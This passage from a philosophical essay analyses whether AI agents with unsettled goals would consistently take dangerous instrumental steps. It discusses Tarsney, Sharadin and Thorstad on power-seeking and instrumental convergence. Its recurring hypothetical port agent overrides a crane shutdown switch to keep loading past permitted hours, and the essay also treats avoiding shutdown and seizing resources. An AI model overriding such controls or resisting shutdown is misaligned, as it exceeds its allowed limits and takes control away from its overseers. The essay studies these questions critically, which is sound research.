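The researchers then trained separate programs to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself, the goal and the walls. The reconstructed maps got about 70% of the squares right and, on average, put the goal less than two squares from its true position. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, so they could have been sensible moves by an agent with a faulty map. Some of these matches are probably luck, since there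 were only four possible moves. The researchers also did not establish that the model relies on the map, because editing its internal activity changed its moves only when they edited every layer at once.

In further tests, the researchers placed a key in the maze. When the model needed the key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

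A measure of scatter can miss a consistent tendency, and the useless key is a small example. The model's wasted moves were rare and varied from run to run, but most of them went in the same direction. Brown and Young's maze agents likewise had orderly preferences among objects that their training had never ranked. Neither study provides much evidence about plans that last for weeks, and even leading models did poorly in mazes they could see only in part.

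### One step that serves several goals

Hägele and colleagues measured how results vary, but a system can take the same intermediate steps even when its results vary. Suppose the port agent works for ten days in the second port. It fills the barge with empties on five days and with solvent on the other five, but on all ten it first overrides the switch that shuts the crane down in the evening. The cargo is unpredictable, but anyone who relies on the switch has the same problem every day.

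Two ideas that philosophers usually discuss separately can be combined into an argument that a system without one settled goal would still take dangerous steps consistently. The first is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, serve very different final goals. The second is supervaluationism, a theory of vague words such as "tall". No exact height separates tall people from the rest, but there are many acceptable places to draw the line. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true outright if it is true wherever we acceptably draw the line, false if it is false wherever we acceptably draw it, and otherwise neither. If Ana is a borderline case, "Ana is tall" is neither true nor false, but "If Ana is tall, so is anyone taller" is true outright.

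The argument applies the same treatment to goals:

1. The facts about a system leave several admissible readings of its goal.
2. On every one of these readings, a certain dangerous step serves the goal better than not taking it.
3. What holds on every admissible reading holds outright.
4. So the step serves the system's goal, even if there is no fact about which goal that is.

If the system is good at finding steps that serve its goal, we should expect it to take this one.

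Suppose the port agent's crane loads five containers an hour for eight hours, and the port switches it off at six. With the override, the crane would run for another four hours. The port has plenty of empty containers and solvent.

| Reading of the goal | Loaded by six | Loaded with the override | Does the reading favour the override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load what is empty | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Load what is grey | 40 | 60 | Yes |
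| Load only what is empty, grey and in the north yard | 0 | 0 | No, it makes no difference |
| Load what is empty, during permitted hours | 40 | 40, plus a breach of the rule | No, it counts against it |

If only the first two readings are open, the argument works, because the override serves the agent's goal whether that goal concerns empties or grey containers. If the third reading is also open, the readings no longer agree, because under the third the second port has nothing for the agent to load. "The override serves the agent's goal" is then neither true nor false, and the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to take the step. The fourth reading is a realistic addition, because if the first port also closed at six and the agent never had an override there, nothing in training distinguished loading empties from loading empties during permitted hours.

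Supervaluationism has no majority rule, so a defender cannot use it to argue that agreement among most readings is enough. A majority would also depend on how we count the readings, which raises the same difficulty as counting possible goals.

An agent that assigns probabilities to the readings, by contrast, can act without agreement among them. One reading that forbids a step restrains this agent more than many on which the step is merely pointless. Suppose it values each extra container at 1. Even if it thinks the indifferent third reading is 90% likely, overriding the switch loses nothing on that reading and gains 20 containers on the first two. But if a breach of permitted hours is worth −100 on the fourth reading, and the only alternatives are the first two, the agent will respect the switch as long as it gives the fourth reading a probability above one in six.

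For an agent to take a dangerous step consistently, the readings of its goal also have to favour the same step. Suppose a port keeps empty containers behind Gate 1 and solvent behind Gate 2, and the agent has reason to open Gate 1 on one reading and Gate 2 on the other. It is then true outright that the agent has reason to open a gate, but it doesn't have reason to open the same gate on both readings. Supervaluationists accept a similar result about height. They hold that some height is the lowest at which people count as tall, but that this isn't true of any particular height. The agent could therefore have reason to gain access to something on every reading and still open different gates on different days.

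Supervaluationism adds little to the argument. If a goal is semantically indeterminate, the readings that fit all of the agent's dispositions already predict the same behaviour, so the principle only allows us to say that the override serves its goal. If training has left the goal open, the finished agent may have one of the goals in the table, and we can reason case by case that it has reason to override whether it is after empties or grey containers. In both cases, the premise that the dangerous step serves every goal still open needs support.

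### When every goal favours power

The most careful test of that premise is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that all we know about its goal is that it is not indifferent among all outcomes.

Sometimes an agent would prefer more power whatever its goal. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent in a weak position can give each a probability between 30% and 40%. In a strong position, each outcome needs a probability of only 10%, so the agent can raise any one to 80%. It therefore does better in the strong position whichever outcome it likes best. Tarsney proves that this holds whenever the stronger position widens the agent's choices in every direction. The agent will also run some risk to reach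 that position, though how much depends on its goal.

Agreement is weaker if the stronger position only adds some options. An agent that has no use for those options will be indifferent between the two positions, like the port agent on the strict reading. An agent with a random goal is then more likely to choose the stronger position, but not certain to.

Most real choices close some options and open others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases power may not predict anything. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have one of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the best expected utility that two agents can get from each kind.

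| What the agent cares about | Power to rule one outcome out | Power to make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding one terrible outcome (worth 0; the others are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Getting one wonderful outcome (worth 1; the others are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first kind of power, while one that is hard to please prefers the second. Unless we know something about an agent's goal, we cannot say which it is more likely to choose. No ranking of situations by power can both cover every pair of situations and predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do.

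The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive if future systems have a good chance of near-total control, and perhaps not very predictive if they live among many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An agent might also dislike the act of seizing power, whatever it leads to. If such agents are included, no step is certain to appeal to every agent, just as the permitted-hours reading breaks the agreement at the port.

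An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If friends are so polite that each would accept any pizza toppings another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's power must at least partly limit another's.

### More power than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that claims about useful steps leave out what the agent would otherwise do, and whether a step makes a goal more likely depends on that. Whatever goal a person called Brett has, Brett almost always has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, but this should worry us only if those are likely to be the only two options.

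The same applies to resources. Seizing an extreme amount would help with almost any goal if the alternative were having none. But an agent will rarely face only those two options, and we could make that choice rarer still by giving every agent a modest income. Sharadin denies the worrying claim that an extreme amount is better than a moderate one for almost any goal. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and the million would leave someone who wants to be middle class worse off.

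Some goals have no natural limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown such goals to be typical, and that having resources is different from pursuing them. A machine that tried to take over every power station might fail badly and do worse than one that rented a few more computers.

A defender could answer that a machine with even an easy goal, such as having one stick of gum, can never be completely sure it has achieved it, and that more resources would let it check again and guard the gum. But trying to seize those resources also brings risks, which may be much greater than the small doubt it would remove.

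Sharadin's objection is strong against the claim that almost any goal requires total control. It helps less with the port's evening switch, because a step can be dangerous without being extreme. Overriding the switch to load for four more hours serves two of the readings better than stopping at six. It may not serve them better than asking the manager for an extension, especially if the manager usually agrees and would remove an agent that touched the switch. Whether the readings agree on the override therefore depends partly on what else the port lets the agent do.

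### From most goals to the goals of one system

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines mathematical results that supposedly show that AI systems will seek power. He argues that these results are little guide to systems that people have designed with some judgment, and that the results tend to portray a system as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to appreciate the reasons not to.

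A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help achieve many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In Thorstad's example, money would help with many of the author's goals, but the author would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too, such as fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, when a system has several goals, a step that serves one may conflict with another, and the more goals it has, the more chances there are for such a conflict.

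The paper concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem is roughly that if we shuffle an agent's values among the possible states of the world, keeping options open is the better choice in at least as many of the shuffles as giving them up. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which is one state, or stay on and settle in any of three others. If we assign four different values to these four states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest value in a quarter of the orders, and the agent does better to stay on in the other three quarters.

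Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which the shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a set of ten connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. The highest value now falls in Dreamland in 10 of 13 cases, or about 77%. If we trust the shuffling, we can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we think a clever agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, then we can't infer much about its choice from the number of states, and this undermines the original result too.

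A defender could say that the differences between the states available to a running system matter to it, while the differences between the dreams do not. This is plausible, but it assumes we know something about what the system values, and the shuffling was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Thorstad also argues that we can infer little about any actual agent from the shuffles. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her could, mathematically, have had the opposite values, but it doesn't follow that they easily might have, given how they grew up. For an AI system, the corresponding question is which goals its training could easily have produced.

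The argument from agreement partly avoids this objection because it considers only the goals that remain open for one particular system. Those few goals could all favour avoiding shutdown even if most possible goals did not. But this narrower focus also means that the theorem doesn't support the argument, since the goals left open by a port agent's training may not favour avoiding shutdown even if most possible goals do.

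Thorstad is also encouraged by how language models respond to badly worded goals. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was asked to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act, as Järviniemi and colleagues showed by comparing models' statements with their actions.

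### What each side would have to show

People who expect a system without a settled goal to be ineffective need evidence from tasks where training left the goal open. They would have to show that repeated runs differ in their intermediate steps as well as their results, and that these differences persist when the system can notice a failed step and try again. The evidence would also need to come from current systems, because the alternative measures suggest that models become more consistent as they get larger.

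Those who expect consistent danger have to start from the goals that a particular system's training and design leave open, including goals with built-in limits. They then need to identify one specific step that all of these goals favour over the realistic alternatives, once the system accounts for the chance of getting caught. If some of the goals don't favour that step, those who predict it need another reason to expect it, such as evidence about how likely each goal is. Even if they succeed, they will have shown only that an unsettled goal fails to protect people, because an agent that definitely wanted to load empties would have the same reason to override the switch.

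An experiment could test both views together. Researchers could train many agents on the first port's containers, then put them in the second port with a working override and record what each agent loads and whether it uses the override. A comparison group would train on examples that settle which containers to load. If agents in the first group loaded different cargo but nearly all used the override, agreement among goals would be a good explanation. If their use of the override varied as much as their cargo, the sceptics would have the better case. Adding a manager who grants extensions on request would show whether the agents still preferred the override when they had an easier way to keep loading.
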